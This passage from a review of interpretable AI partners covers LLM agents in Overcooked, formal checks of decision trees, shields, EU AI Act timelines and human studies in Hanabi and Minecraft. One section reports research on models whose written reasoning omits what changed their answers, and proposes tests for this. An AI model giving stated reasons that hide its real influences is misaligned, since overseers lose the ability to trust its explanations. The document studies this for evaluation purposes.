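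ProAgent scored higher than five methods based on self-play or population training when paired with other AI agents. When paired with models of human players, its average score was over 10% higher than that of the best earlier method. Zhang, Yang and colleagues describe ProAgent as interpretable because anyone can read its analysis and its guess.

CausalPlan, the strongest baseline in the comparison with Co-π-tree, learns from recorded games how earlier actions and the state of the kitchen influence an agent's next action, and uses this to rescore the actions that the language model suggests. The rescoring can favour an action that the model's text did not support, which makes the text a less reliable guide to the final choice.

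In ProAgent, the model writes its analysis before its plan, so the analysis is part of its input when it chooses an action, but it may not determine the choice. The last step checks whether the guess about the teammate was correct, but not whether it affected the choice. The model might write that its partner is fetching a dish, then fetch an onion because that is the usual action in the example scenes in its instructions.

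Instructions in the prompt can also shape the reasons a model gives. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) prints the prompt for a version of ProAgent that makes burritos, which includes an instruction to infer the teammate's intentions from their position, what they are holding and which stations are nearby. If the model's reasons then include the teammate's position, that may simply be because the prompt listed it.

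### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Experiments outside these games show that a language model's stated reasons can leave out what changed its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the correct option was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, including when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it that did not mention the pattern.

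In the 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Anthropic researchers added hints to questions for models that reason at length before they answer. When a hint changed the answer, the written reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases on average, and that of DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now well behind the best available, and answering multiple-choice questions is quite different from coordinating in a shared kitchen. Still, the results are a good reason to test ProAgent's explanations before accepting them.

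Such a test would be easy to run. One could stop ProAgent after it has written its analysis, change "my partner will deliver the soup" to "my partner will fetch an onion", and let it continue. If the plan rarely changes in situations where it should, the stated prediction has little influence on the decision. This test applies the idea behind Grupen's interventions to sentences. A model could still respond sensibly to the edited sentence while leaving some other influence on its decision out of the analysis. With Co-π-tree, by contrast, a reader can check in the code whether the action depends on the prediction.

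Representing a partner's thoughts in words may also make agents coordinate less well. *ToM2Vec* (2026) gives language-model agents a set of learned numbers that represent their partner, in place of a written description. This worked better than prompting agents to consider their partner's intentions or training them to put their partner's reasoning into words. In Overcooked, it raised the score by an average of 17.3 points with a partner based on GPT-5.4, although the agent had trained only with a much smaller model. People cannot read these numbers as they would a sentence, so to find out whether the numbers carried information about the particular partner, the researchers had to corrupt the text from which the agent derived them and measure the effect.

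## Formal checks, audits and legal requirements

Testing an explanation shows whether it holds in the cases tested, while a formal check can cover every case in a mathematical model of the task. *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* gives this as a reason to use decision trees, whose rules Chen and colleagues expect experts or software to verify easily. This is true for small trees, but the proof is only as reliable as the model, and the human partner is the hardest part of the task to model.

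### Checking a four-rule cook

To check a tree, a program lists every path from the top to a leaf and writes each one as a set of conditions and an action. For each path, it then adds the conditions under which the action would break a stated property, and passes the result to a solver. The solver either finds a situation that meets all the conditions, called a counterexample, or proves that none exists. If no path has a counterexample, the property always holds.

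Suppose a hypothetical AI cook works in a kitchen with one pot and chooses a new action each time it finishes the last:

```
soup ready?
    yes: AI holding a dish?
             yes: serve the soup      (path 1)
             no:  fetch a dish        (path 2)
    no:  pot needs onions?
             yes: add an onion        (path 3)
             no:  wait                (path 4)
```

The designer wants the AI to leave the soup to a partner who already has a dish. The property is that the AI never chooses to fetch a dish when a soup is ready and its partner is holding a dish. Only path 2 ends in fetching a dish, so only path 2 could break it. Let $r$ mean that a soup is ready, $a$ that the AI is holding a dish and $p$ that the partner is holding one. The solver looks for a situation that satisfies

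$$(r \wedge \neg a) \wedge (r \wedge p)$$

The first bracket is the path and the second is the forbidden situation. The solver finds one immediately: a soup is ready, the partner has a dish and the AI does not. The fault is that path 2 never asks about the partner, so the designer adds a question to it:

```
             no:  partner holding a dish?
                      yes: wait           (path 2a)
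                      no:  fetch a dish   (path 2b)
```

Now only path 2b ends in fetching a dish, and the formula becomes $(r \wedge \neg a \wedge \neg p) \wedge (r \wedge p)$. No situation satisfies it, because the partner would have to be both holding a dish and not holding one, so the property holds in every situation. A person can check this by reading the five short paths, and a solver can do the same for a tree with hundreds of paths.

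### Adding the person

This proof needs no assumption about the person, because the property restricts only what the AI chooses. But the AI can follow its rule and still duplicate the person's work. If the person is standing beside the dishes with empty hands, the AI will go to get a dish. The person may take one a moment later, and both cooks will then go for the same soup.

A more useful property would describe the pair, for example that once a soup is ready, someone serves it within 30 steps. The repaired cook can violate this, because if the person picks up a dish and then stands still, the AI waits for the rest of the game. The original cook would have fetched a dish and served the soup. To prove the new property, the designer has to make assumptions about the person, such as that when holding a dish they serve a ready soup within 20 steps, and that they never block the AI for long.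 The solver then does not check situations in which the person does anything else.

A better tree would not remove the need for an assumption. If the person stands still with a dish from the moment the soup is ready, and the AI's hands are empty, no policy can obey the first property and still get the soup served. The designer could relax that property by letting the AI fetch a dish after waiting ten steps, but the tree would then need a timer as a feature.

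*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) describes the same difficulty with two artificial agents. Each chooses 0 or 1, and the only unsafe outcome is that both choose 1. The team gets the most reward if the first agent chooses 1 and the second chooses 0. If the first agent has to be safe whatever the second does, it can never choose 1, so the team loses its best option. The first agent can safely choose 1 if the second is bound to choose 0. The paper's method checks a whole set of such guarantees together and then restricts each agent to actions that meet its own guarantee.

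Nobody can restrict a person in this way, so in a kitchen shared with a person, the promise becomes a prediction about human behaviour, and only observations of people can support it.

### From toy Pong to longer proofs

In 2018, Bastani and colleagues checked several of the trees that VIPER had copied from networks. The most complete proof concerned their simplified Pong, in which a ball bounces around a screen and a paddle guards the bottom edge. The game can go on for ever, so they proved a property that repeats: a ball that starts in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. If $Y$ is the set of states with the ball in the upper half and $f$ is the rule that moves the ball and paddle, the property is

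$$\left(s_0 \in Y \ \wedge\ \bigwedge_{t=1}^{40} s_t = f\big(s_{t-1}, \pi(s_{t-1})\big)\right) \ \Rightarrow\ \bigvee_{t=1}^{40} s_t \in Y$$

The large symbols mean "and" and "or" over all 40 steps. A tree splits the states into regions and assigns one action to each, and within a region the ball and paddle move in straight lines. The formula therefore reduces to linear inequalities, which the Z3 solver can handle.

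Z3 found the failure mentioned earlier, in which the paddle moves back and forth and may miss a ball that starts near the edge of the screen. Bastani and colleagues traced this to a region where the tree chose a clearly poor action. They added one question at the top of the tree to override that action, ran the check again and proved that the tree never loses. Making the paddle slightly longer also worked. Each check took under five seconds. They could not tell whether the original network would fail from some other position.

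Their other proofs were more limited:

- For the Atari version of Pong they had no model of how the game moves, so they measured robustness, or how far the observed state can shift before the tree changes its action. This took under 2.9 seconds for each of five states. A verifier for neural networks, run on a separately trained network, took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and hit a one-hour limit on the fifth. Robustness isn't safety, though, since a tree that always makes the same wrong move is perfectly robust.
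- For a cart that balances a pole while moving right, they proved that a tree with one question keeps the pole up for ten steps, using a simplified linear model of the physics. A full game lasts 200 steps.
- They also tried to prove that a cart returns to rest after a small disturbance. Neither the tree nor its network had this property, even though both had perfect scores. A new tree, copied from a controller designed for stability, did have it for small disturbances.

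The more recent *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) proves properties over longer periods and uses failed proofs to improve the tree. It starts with a box that contains all the allowed starting states. At each step, it cuts this region along the tree's thresholds and moves each piece according to its leaf's action. If a piece reaches an unsafe state, *VESPA* traces it back to the situations that led there, starts about half of the next training games from those situations, and then checks the new tree.

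In the cart-and-pole task, this raised the average number of steps proved safe from 63.8 to at least 92.7, out of a target of 200. In 53 of 60 runs on a task where a car has to climb a hill, it turned an unsafe tree into one that provably reaches the top within 200 steps. High scores were a poor guide to safety, since none of the tested cart-and-pole trees with nearly perfect scores passed the check for all 200 steps. The check could guarantee only 27 steps for one of them. Because the boxes overestimate where the cart can go, a tree that passes the check is proved safe, but a safe tree can still fail, so this one may be safer than its result suggests.

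### Checking a team of drones

All of these tasks have a single agent. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* applies formal checks to teams of drones that exchange messages while looking for three targets on a grid. It copies each drone's network into a decision tree and translates the tree into a model for PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of events in systems with a finite number of states.

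A model of the whole team would be far too large, so PRISM checks two drones at a time. The chance of any collision can't exceed the sum over all pairs:

$$P(\text{any collision}) \le \sum_{i<j} P(i \text{ and } j \text{ collide})$$

For five drones, the total was 0.3%, below the required 1%. The team met 16 of its 18 requirements, including all five about safety. One of the two it missed was to find every target within 200 steps at least 50% of the time, which it did 43.8% of the time.

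The inequality is exact, but the probabilities in it are estimates. While PRISM examines one pair, the other drones move at random with frequencies taken from 1,000 recorded games. The paper calculates that errors in these estimates could add up to 1.68 percentage points for the 21 pairs in a team of seven. This exceeds the 1% limit, so in the paper's own worst case the seven drones might not meet the requirement, although the paper states that the total remains well below the limit.

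There is also a gap between the trees and the networks they copy, since the two choose the same action 97.9% of the time. Over 200 steps, the guaranteed limit on the network's collision probability is the tree's 0.3% plus 200 times the 2.1% disagreement, or about 420%, which is too high to guarantee anything. The paper acknowledges this and relies instead on 10,000 simulated games, in which the networks collided 0.2% of the time. That is good evidence, but it comes from testing rather than proof. Using the trees themselves to fly would close this gap, but not the gap in the estimates of how the neighbours behave.

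If one of the neighbours were a person, those estimates would have to come from recordings of people. Like the cloned cooks, the estimates could miss some of what people do, and the calculated probability would then be wrong for the partners that matter most.

### Verifying networks directly

Software can also check a network without copying it into a tree. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) finds that the most mature tools check one decision at a time, over a range of inputs. For example, they can determine whether any sensor reading a robot might receive when an obstacle is straight ahead would make the network drive forward. The rule that the cook must not fetch a dish when its partner has one also concerns a single decision, so if a network used the same few yes/no features as the tree, software could probably prove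 whether it follows the rule too.

Formal checks get harder as the network grows, because the worst-case running time rises exponentially with its size. Properties that span many steps are even harder to check, and Marzari and colleagues list networks with memory and teams of agents as open challenges. If a network has memory, a tool has to consider every internal state the network could be in. Most tools also include states that no real game would produce, and these can cause false alarms.

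Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the risk of a wrong action instead of proving that there is none. They record the network's memory states during training and teach a classifier to recognise which ones can occur in a given situation. They then draw many random memory states, keep those the classifier accepts, and count how often the network chooses a wrong action.

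The classifier makes the estimate much more accurate. On a small grid, an exact calculation put the rate of wrong actions at 1.44%. The method estimated 1.42%, while random memories without the classifier gave 23.87%. For two agents that must push a box together, the estimate was 1.73%, with a margin of error of 2.12 percentage points at 99% confidence, so the true rate could be close to zero or more than twice the estimate.

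This method examines each agent separately and reports the worse one. That works when each agent has a known correct action, such as pushing when it is in front of the box. It would miss cases where two actions are each reasonable but clash, which is the typical failure between partners with different conventions.

### Blocking unsafe actions and searching for failures

A shield is a program that runs alongside a policy and blocks actions that could lead to a violation. It works with any policy, interpretable or not, but needs a model of each action's possible outcomes. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a shield in a grid world where an agent has to reach a goal and avoid capture by an adversary. The shield assumes the adversary makes the worst possible move, and the shielded agent soon learned to do both. In another grid world, with lava, an agent without a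 shield earned a reasonable reward but made unsafe moves throughout training.

In a multi-agent system, each agent needs a shield that works from that agent's limited view. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) compares two such shields and finds that the better one prevented all collisions while the agents still performed their task well.

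For a human partner, the worst-case assumption is the safest choice because it doesn't depend on the person behaving sensibly, but it may make the AI useless. In a narrow kitchen, a person could step into almost any square, so a shield that rules out every possible collision might keep the AI in a corner. A shield also can't make an AI helpful, because it only removes options. For example, a collision shield wouldn't stop the repaired cook from waiting forever.

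Testing requires only a simulator, not a proof or a model of the task. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, look for starting positions from which a team will do badly. Their method, DisQ, compares the estimates of future reward that many agents' networks produce. Teammates share a reward, so their estimates should roughly agree. If one agent's estimate is 100 and another's is 20, at least one is wrong, and the agents may be about to work against each other. DisQ runs only the games whose starting positions show unusually large disagreement.

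In a two-agent game called Speaker Listener, random testing found failures in 5% of games. A search that gradually altered the starting positions to lower the score found failures in 10.8% of games, and adding DisQ to that search raised the rate to 22.7%. DisQ doesn't always find more failures. In one three-agent game, adding it to random testing lowered the rate from 5% to 3.4%.

A "failure" here is a score as low as the worst 5% of randomly chosen games, so it need not involve danger or poor coordination. More importantly for human partners, DisQ could compare two AI teammates but not an AI and a person, because a person has no network to read an estimate from. The search for rational but incompatible partners by Lauffer and colleagues, described earlier, seems closer to what a human partner would need, since it varies the partner and not just the starting position.

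These methods have reached teams of different sizes, and their results mean different things:

| Approach | Multi-agent problem | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trees checked with PRISM | 7 drones on a 20×20 grid, in 3 hours 46 minutes (5 drones: 52 minutes) | Estimated limit on the chance of a collision |
| Networks with memory (Marzari and Marchesini) | 2 agents pushing a box on a 20×20 grid, in under 0.1 seconds | Estimated rate of wrong actions |
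| Shields with promises (Adalat and colleagues) | 6 cooperative environments | Guarantee that holds if every agent keeps its promise |
| Testing with DisQ (Gross and colleagues) | 2 to 6 agents, up to 1,000 games per test | Examples of failures |

In all four, the partners are other artificial agents.

### What an audit of the tree leaves out

An auditor who proves a property of a decision tree has not checked the rest of the system. The tree takes named features as input, and separate code computes them. If that code fails to detect the dish in the partner's hand, the repaired cook will fetch one too. The proof that the tree never fetches a dish when the feature "partner holding a dish" is true remains correct, but it doesn't cover this case because the code has wrongly set the feature to false.

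In the drone study, much depended on this code. Trees that used the drones' raw observations agreed with the networks only 78.2% of the time, and 50 hand-designed features raised this to 97.9%. One of these features represents how much attention a network pays to each neighbour. PRISM replaces it with a lookup table that matches the network 96.2% of the time. Few of the trees' splits use this feature, so the effect is probably small, but an auditor who read only the trees would not know the table existed.

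The code that carries out actions can also go wrong. Suppose both cooks go for the same soup and the person gets there first. The AI is holding a dish, the pot is empty, and path 3 has it add an onion. It needs a free hand to pick up the onion, so the low-level code has to put the dish down first. If the programmer forgot this, the AI might stand there with its dish for the rest of the game, although nothing in the tree is wrong. Co-π-tree's executor or the path planner of Paleja and colleagues could have a similar fault, so an auditor should also check this code and test the complete system in play.

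Finally, people may change the tree after the audit. A user might decide that path 2a makes the AI look lazy and delete it, which would bring back the original fault. For small trees, the software can catch such faults by repeating the proof in seconds after every edit, as Bastani and colleagues did after their repairs. But this only works if someone has written down the properties and the editing tool runs the check. An edit could also pass the check and still confuse a partner used to the old version.

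None of these studies reports a check on a coordinating system in everyday use. Marzari and colleagues think the lack of firm guarantees still limits the use of reinforcement learning where mistakes have serious consequences.

### EU law

In the European Union, the AI Act sets obligations for high-risk systems, but these do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it postponed these obligations and entered into force on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, gives the new dates:

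- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment, education, biometrics, migration and access to essential services
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products

The Act also covers companies outside the EU that sell AI systems there, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

A robot that cooks or carries things beside a person would probably count as machinery, which the EU regulates separately under *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023). The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I because applying both laws at once might create overlaps (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, the practical effect is to take machinery out of the AI Act's technical obligations. The developer of a robot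 cook would therefore mainly follow machinery law, and the August 2028 date matters less for such a robot than it first appears. A program that assigns shifts to human workers might instead fall under the rules for employment. An AI that only plays Overcooked would probably fall under neither law.

The new dates and the move to machinery law give trees no advantage over networks. A system can offer some transparency, human oversight and records without a readable policy. A developer can tell users what a network is for and where it tends to fail, a supervisor can stop a robot without understanding its policy, and a log can list everything a network observed and did. With a tree, the log could also include the path that led to each action. After an accident, an investigator could then see which rule the robot had followed and whether the features it relied on were correct at the time.

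## Experiments in which people play with rule-based and learned partners

A log of the rules a robot followed can help an investigator afterwards, but a person working with an AI usually sees only its actions. In several experiments, people played Hanabi with agents that follow hand-written rules and with agents that learned by trial and error. The players did not see either kind of policy. In the first experiment, people clearly preferred the rule-based agent. In the largest, some neural networks were among the best-liked partners.

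### SmartBot and Other-Play

In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) expected people to score higher with a learned partner and to prefer it. They picked the strongest available rule-based and learned agents. The rule-based agent was SmartBot, written by Arthur O'Dwyer, which averaged 23.0 points with a copy of itself, more than any other rule-based agent at the time. The learned agent was a network trained by Other-Play, which discourages arbitrary conventions, and it had the best published cross-play score.

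The 29 participants joined by video call. After a practice game, each played three games with one agent and three with the other, without knowing which was which. The researchers varied the order between participants. After every game, participants rated twelve statements, such as "I understand the agent's intentions", from 1 to 7. At the end, they answered eight questions comparing the two agents.

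The scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.709). This doesn't prove the agents were equally good. The sample was small, at 29 people, and scores varied widely, partly because some decks are harder than others. Among the five people whose totals differed most between the agents, four did better with Other-Play.

The preferences were much clearer. People preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, understood it better and felt better understood by it. They also thought it was more reliable, played better and had a better grasp of the game. All seven differences were statistically significant. Only the question about mental workload showed no clear difference. Participants' comments suggest this was because some found Other-Play undemanding after they had given up trying to work with it. One complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

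Even people who scored far more with Other-Play could dislike it. The paper singles out three participants who reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play, and the one with the highest total over all six games. The totals below are for three games, so the maximum is 75:

| Participant | Total with Other-Play | Total with SmartBot | Preferred partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68 | 54 | SmartBot |
| 6 | 57 | 28 | SmartBot (strongest possible rating) |
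| 19 | 68 | 48 | SmartBot (strongest possible rating) |
| 20 | 70 | 35 | SmartBot (strongest possible rating) |

These four aren't typical, since the researchers chose them for their high scores. But all of them had seen that their games went much better with Other-Play, and they still wanted the other partner.

Across all participants, ratings of how well the team was playing rose slightly with the score (r = 0.28). Ratings of how well the agent was playing did not correlate significantly with the score, so people must have judged the agent mainly on something else.

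### Experienced players and novices

Most of the dislike of Other-Play came from experienced players. Siu and colleagues compared 19 "experts", who rated their own Hanabi experience above 5 out of 7, with 10 "novices", who rated it at 5 or lower. The two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Novices rated Other-Play about as highly as SmartBot, but experts rated it much lower. On the statements about teamwork, comfort and mutual understanding, the experts' ratings of Other-Play were more than one standard deviation below the novices'.

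The researchers suggest that experts make decisions by recognising familiar situations, which is difficult with a partner that plays unpredictably. Experienced players also tend to agree on conventions before a game and discuss them afterwards. Other-Play prepares an agent for partners who have made no prior agreements and were trained for such encounters, and few human players fit that description. Another, simpler reason may be that experts are more likely than novices to notice when a partner ignores a good hint.

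The paper also reports that experience correlated with higher scores when people played with SmartBot but not with Other-Play. The correlations were 0.25 and 0.19, and only the first was statistically significant. They are too close to show a real difference between the agents, so the result is weak evidence that experts could use their knowledge only with SmartBot.

### Eight agents and 241 people

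After finding that people can dislike a partner they score well with, the same group looked for properties of an agent that predict how people will rate it. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of eight agents, including SmartBot, Other-Play, agents trained by off-belief learning and one that moved at random. The researchers first measured, without human players, the variety of each agent's actions, how well it played with other AI agents, and how often it made a move when a clearly better one was available. Then 241 people played with the agents and rated their teamwork after each block of games. Players could also click to mark a move as questionable.

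People rated the off-belief agents, which are neural networks, among the highest and above rule-based agents, so a general dislike of learned partners can't explain the 2021 result. Off-belief learning starts from the literal meaning of hints, so a person who takes hints literally may be misled less often. This explanation is a guess, but it would fit the earlier tests with a clone of human players, in which off-belief agents scored much higher than Other-Play agents.

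People's scores with an agent only weakly predicted their ratings. Without the random agent, the correlation was 0.20, so score accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings. Leaving out the random agent makes sense because it scores very poorly and people don't want it as a partner. Including it would make score look like a better guide to choosing between competent partners than it is.

Siu and colleagues found that several of the measures taken without people predicted ratings better than the score did. People gave much lower ratings to agents that discarded cards they had enough information to identify as playable. Suppose the red pile has reached 2, and you have used hints to tell the agent that it is holding a red 3. Playing the card earns a point at no risk. Discarding it recovers a hint token but wastes the card and the hints you gave about it. You can see that this is a mistake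 without knowing anything about the agent's policy. The frustrated participant in the first study complained about something similar.

Before anyone plays with an agent, developers can check whether it throws away playable cards. The 2021 paper had already suggested filters that stop learned agents from making "obvious" errors, and such a filter would work even if the network stayed unreadable. But the correlation doesn't show that adding a filter would raise people's ratings. There were only eight agents, and those that throw away playable cards may also have other faults that people dislike. Testing the same network with and without the filter would show whether the filter itself improves ratings.

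### Why SmartBot lost its lead

The 2025 paper describes people's ratings of SmartBot and Other-Play as comparable and says that this matches the earlier study. It does match the earlier scores, but participants in that study clearly preferred SmartBot.

The most likely explanation is that the second study had less experienced players. About two thirds of the participants in the 2021 study were experts, but only 93 of the 241 in the second rated their familiarity with Hanabi at 4 or higher. Since novices in the 2021 study rated the two agents about equally, a group of mostly novices should show little difference on average.

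The two studies also measured preference differently. In 2021, people who had just played with both agents had to say which one they preferred. In the follow-up, the ratings that people gave after each block were added up. A direct choice can reveal a small but consistent preference that separate ratings miss. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the experts in the first study also rated Other-Play much lower in the questions after each game. Comparing the ratings of only the experienced players in the larger study would be a good way to check.

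### Adding a human partner

Neither study shows how an AI partner compares with another person. Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, had 94 students play two games with another person, two with a rule-based agent called Piers and two with a learned agent called Rainbow. The main purpose was to test two new questionnaires. One measures perceived cooperativity, or how capable and cooperative a partner seems, and the other measures the sense of being a team. Students answered on a scale from 1 (completely disagree) to 6 (completely agree), with these average results:

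| Scale or statement | Human | Piers (rules) | Rainbow (learned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived cooperativity, 14 statements | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| It was predictable how the partner would react | 3.7 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| The partner made clear what it wanted to achieve | 3.8 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| The partner was dependable | 4.4 | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| The partner could use information I shared | 4.6 | 4.3 | 2.6 |
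| My own contribution and support, 3 statements | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

The students rated Piers slightly but significantly less cooperative than the human partners, and the difference in the sense of being a team was not significant. Piers and the human partners both scored 3.7 for predictability, not far above the midpoint of the scale. The students learned whether each partner was a person or an AI after playing but before giving their ratings, which may have raised the ratings of the human partners. It shouldn't have affected the comparison between the two agents, since both had the same label.

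Rainbow's low ratings are not good evidence against learned partners in general, because it had learned Hanabi by playing only with Piers. Attig and colleagues expected it to come last for this reason, and used it to check that the questionnaires could detect a poor partner. An agent trained with off-belief learning might have done much better.

The students rated their own contribution about the same whoever they played with (last row of the table). Among students playing with Rainbow, those who rated their own contribution higher tended to rate the agent as less competent (r = −0.36). People may therefore blame a partner for failures that come from a mismatch between the two players' habits. Hanabi gives players little choice about whether to cooperate, though, so there may have been few real differences in contribution to report. Attig and colleagues leave it to future work to relate the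 ratings to how well the teams played.

### Rule-based partners that mislead people

Rule-based agents also differ widely as partners. Fukushima and colleagues used their convention gap to analyse 2,040 games that 228 people had played with three hand-written agents. A program randomly assigned an agent to each game.

The agent called Outer plays cards that it knows are safe and gives informative hints. Intentional chooses each hint by considering what it wants the person to do. Full does the same and also reads the person's hints as signals to play or discard. People took similar risks with all three, if one considers only the literal content of the hints, but the results were very different:

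| | Outer | Intentional | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted failure rate of people's plays | 40.6% | 37.9% | 38.5% |
| Actual failure rate | 34.4% | 17.6% | 14.4% |
| Actual failure rate when people played right after a hint | 30.8% | 8.3% | 7.6% |
| Share of hinted cards that were playable | 43.5% | 59.3% | 57.4% |

Outer's hints were slightly more informative than the other agents' hints, measured by how many possibilities they ruled out across the person's whole hand, but the cards they pointed to were less often playable. A person who takes a hint to mean "play this card" will therefore lose more lives with Outer. People averaged 2.9 points with Outer and 12.1 with Intentional, counting a game as zero if the team lost all its lives.

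Two active participants made 53% of the plays in these games. The difference between Outer and the other agents remained when the researchers excluded these two participants, and when they compared games that the same people played with different agents.

Outer's strategy is easy to describe in a sentence, but people who didn't know it often misread its hints. Telling them the strategy might have helped, so the games show only that a simple set of rules doesn't by itself make an agent's behaviour easy to interpret.

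### Predictable behaviour and readable form

The participants in these Hanabi experiments did not see the agents' rules. If a researcher had secretly replaced SmartBot with a neural network that made exactly the same moves, participants would have had no reason to rate it differently. They therefore preferred SmartBot for the way it played, and their preference is not evidence that people prefer interpretable policies.

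The 2021 paper concludes that researchers need learning methods that produce legible and predictable policies, and it mentions transparent models and explanations after training as ways to achieve this. The experiment supports the goal, at least for experienced players, but it doesn't show that either approach would work. The off-belief agents' high ratings show that people can like a partner that has neither a transparent model nor explanations.

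Even the evidence about predictability is indirect. People rated how well they understood an agent, but nobody stopped the game to ask them to predict its next move. A player might feel that they understand SmartBot and still be wrong about what it will do, so the ratings in both studies by Siu and colleagues are best read as measures of how a partner seemed to players.

Hand-written rules could still have an indirect advantage. Programmers often base them on strategies that people use, as they did with Piers, so the resulting agents may share more of people's conventions. If so, the advantage comes from the source of the strategy, so a network trained on human games could also have it, while rules found by a search program might not.

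Outside Hanabi, a small experiment found the opposite preference. In *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (2026), 15 people played against three kinds of agent. One followed a behaviour tree, a hand-designed structure of conditions and actions common in video games. This agent received the lowest ratings on every question, and only one person chose it as the most human-like, but it won 13.3% of its games against people, compared with 1.1% for an agent trained purely by reinforcement learning. The agents were opponents, and people may want different things from an opponent and a partner. Still, the result is another reason not to expect people always to prefer hand-written behaviour.

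### Other games, other players and longer acquaintance

In Overcooked, scores and people's preferences have agreed more closely. Yang and colleagues had 66 people play with their partner-predicting agent and two other learned agents. Their agent averaged 476 points, compared with 370 and 356 for the others, and 48 of the 66 people ranked it first. In *Controllable Complementarity* (2025), people compared a self-play agent with one trained with Behavior Shaping. In every layout except Forced Coordination, the agent with the higher scores also had the better ratings.

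The contrast with Hanabi may be partly due to the size of the score difference. People probably notice and like it when a partner helps the team earn over a quarter more points, but when two partners score about the same, as SmartBot and Other-Play did, other aspects of their play can decide which one people prefer. This doesn't explain the four players in the first table, who had much higher totals with the partner they liked less.

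The games also differ in how partners communicate. In Hanabi, hints are scarce and players can infer something from almost every move, so it is hard to ignore a partner who misreads signals or sends confusing ones. In a kitchen game, players can often see what their partner is carrying and walk around them. Siu and colleagues warn against applying their 2021 results to games without Hanabi's tight coordination and restricted communication.

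The samples are also narrow. Attig and colleagues' participants were students with an average age of 23, and 74 of the 94 were women. Most participants in the 2021 study were experienced Hanabi players. Its researchers argue that the experts' reaction matters because experts are likely to be the first to use AI partners in their fields. This is reasonable, but an expert nurse or machine operator would normally receive training with a new system, whereas the Hanabi experts had to work out an unfamiliar partner's habits for themselves.

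They also had little time to do so. Participants played two games with each partner in the study by Attig and colleagues, and three with each agent in the 2021 study. In the 2021 study, scores were higher in the second block of games than in the first, so people were still learning when the experiment ended. With more practice, they might have learned what Other-Play's hints meant and liked it better. They might also have become more annoyed by mistakes that it never corrected. The ratings are first impressions, and someone who works beside the same robot every day might judge it differently.

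Longer experiments are expensive, so researchers sometimes use simulated people. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) provides networks trained partly on human games as test partners for Hanabi agents. Developers can cheaply run thousands of games with them and compare the scores. But developers can't learn from simulated players whether people would trust the agent or feel like giving up, and the 2025 study suggests that scores are a poor substitute for asking people about this.

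## Experiments in which people see their partner's policy

The Hanabi players had to work out their partners' habits from the moves they saw. In three other experiments, researchers told people about their partner's policy directly, through a full decision tree, a short written message or a spoken announcement. Only one of these studies tested people's understanding, and it found that the information helped. The effects on team performance were mixed. In the cleanest comparison, people who saw their partner's decision tree did no better than people who played with the same partner but didn't see the tree.

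### Predicting a partner in Minecraft

*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2021) reports two studies in the building game Minecraft. A person and an AI had to complete a four-level house made of 89 pieces. The AI could gather materials and craft some items, but only the person could build. They shared materials through a chest.

The researchers wrote the AI's policy by hand as two decision trees with four leaves each. One tree inferred what the person was doing, and the other used that inference to choose the AI's action. The second tree changed as construction of the house progressed. The studies therefore show how people use a small, tidy policy written by hand, and learned policies may be harder to use.

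The first study measured situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening, why, and what will happen next. It had 48 participants, who watched the game without playing. Each of them watched three episodes of about ten minutes, and every two minutes the researchers interrupted with multiple-choice questions about three levels of awareness:

- Perception: what the person and the AI are doing now.
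- Comprehension: what the AI is able to do, and which facts its policy takes into account.
- Projection: what the AI will do next, what it would do in a different situation, and what would have to change for it to do something more helpful.

Participants could see the AI's view of the game in all three episodes. In one, they saw no explanation. In another, they saw a status message, a short phrase that gave the trees' current output. In the third, they saw the trees with the active path highlighted.

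Explanations made no difference to perception, presumably because people could already see what was happening. Status messages and full trees both improved comprehension, but only the full trees significantly improved projection compared with no explanation (p < 0.05). This makes sense because a status message gives the AI's current action but not the conditions under which it would act differently.

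The projection questions are close to a test of simulatability, so this is fairly direct evidence that people can use a readable policy to predict a partner. The comprehension result is less impressive, since some of those questions asked which facts the policy uses, and the tree lists them. The participants also only watched, and a tree with four leaves is easy to understand.

### Building the house together

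In the second study, 30 people with at least 20 hours of Minecraft experience played the game. Each first built the house alone, then built it three more times with an AI. They believed they were working with three different AIs, but the AI was the same each time and only the explanation changed. Half the participants got explanations of both trees, and the other half got explanations only of the tree that chose the AI's actions. The researchers measured how long each team took to finish.

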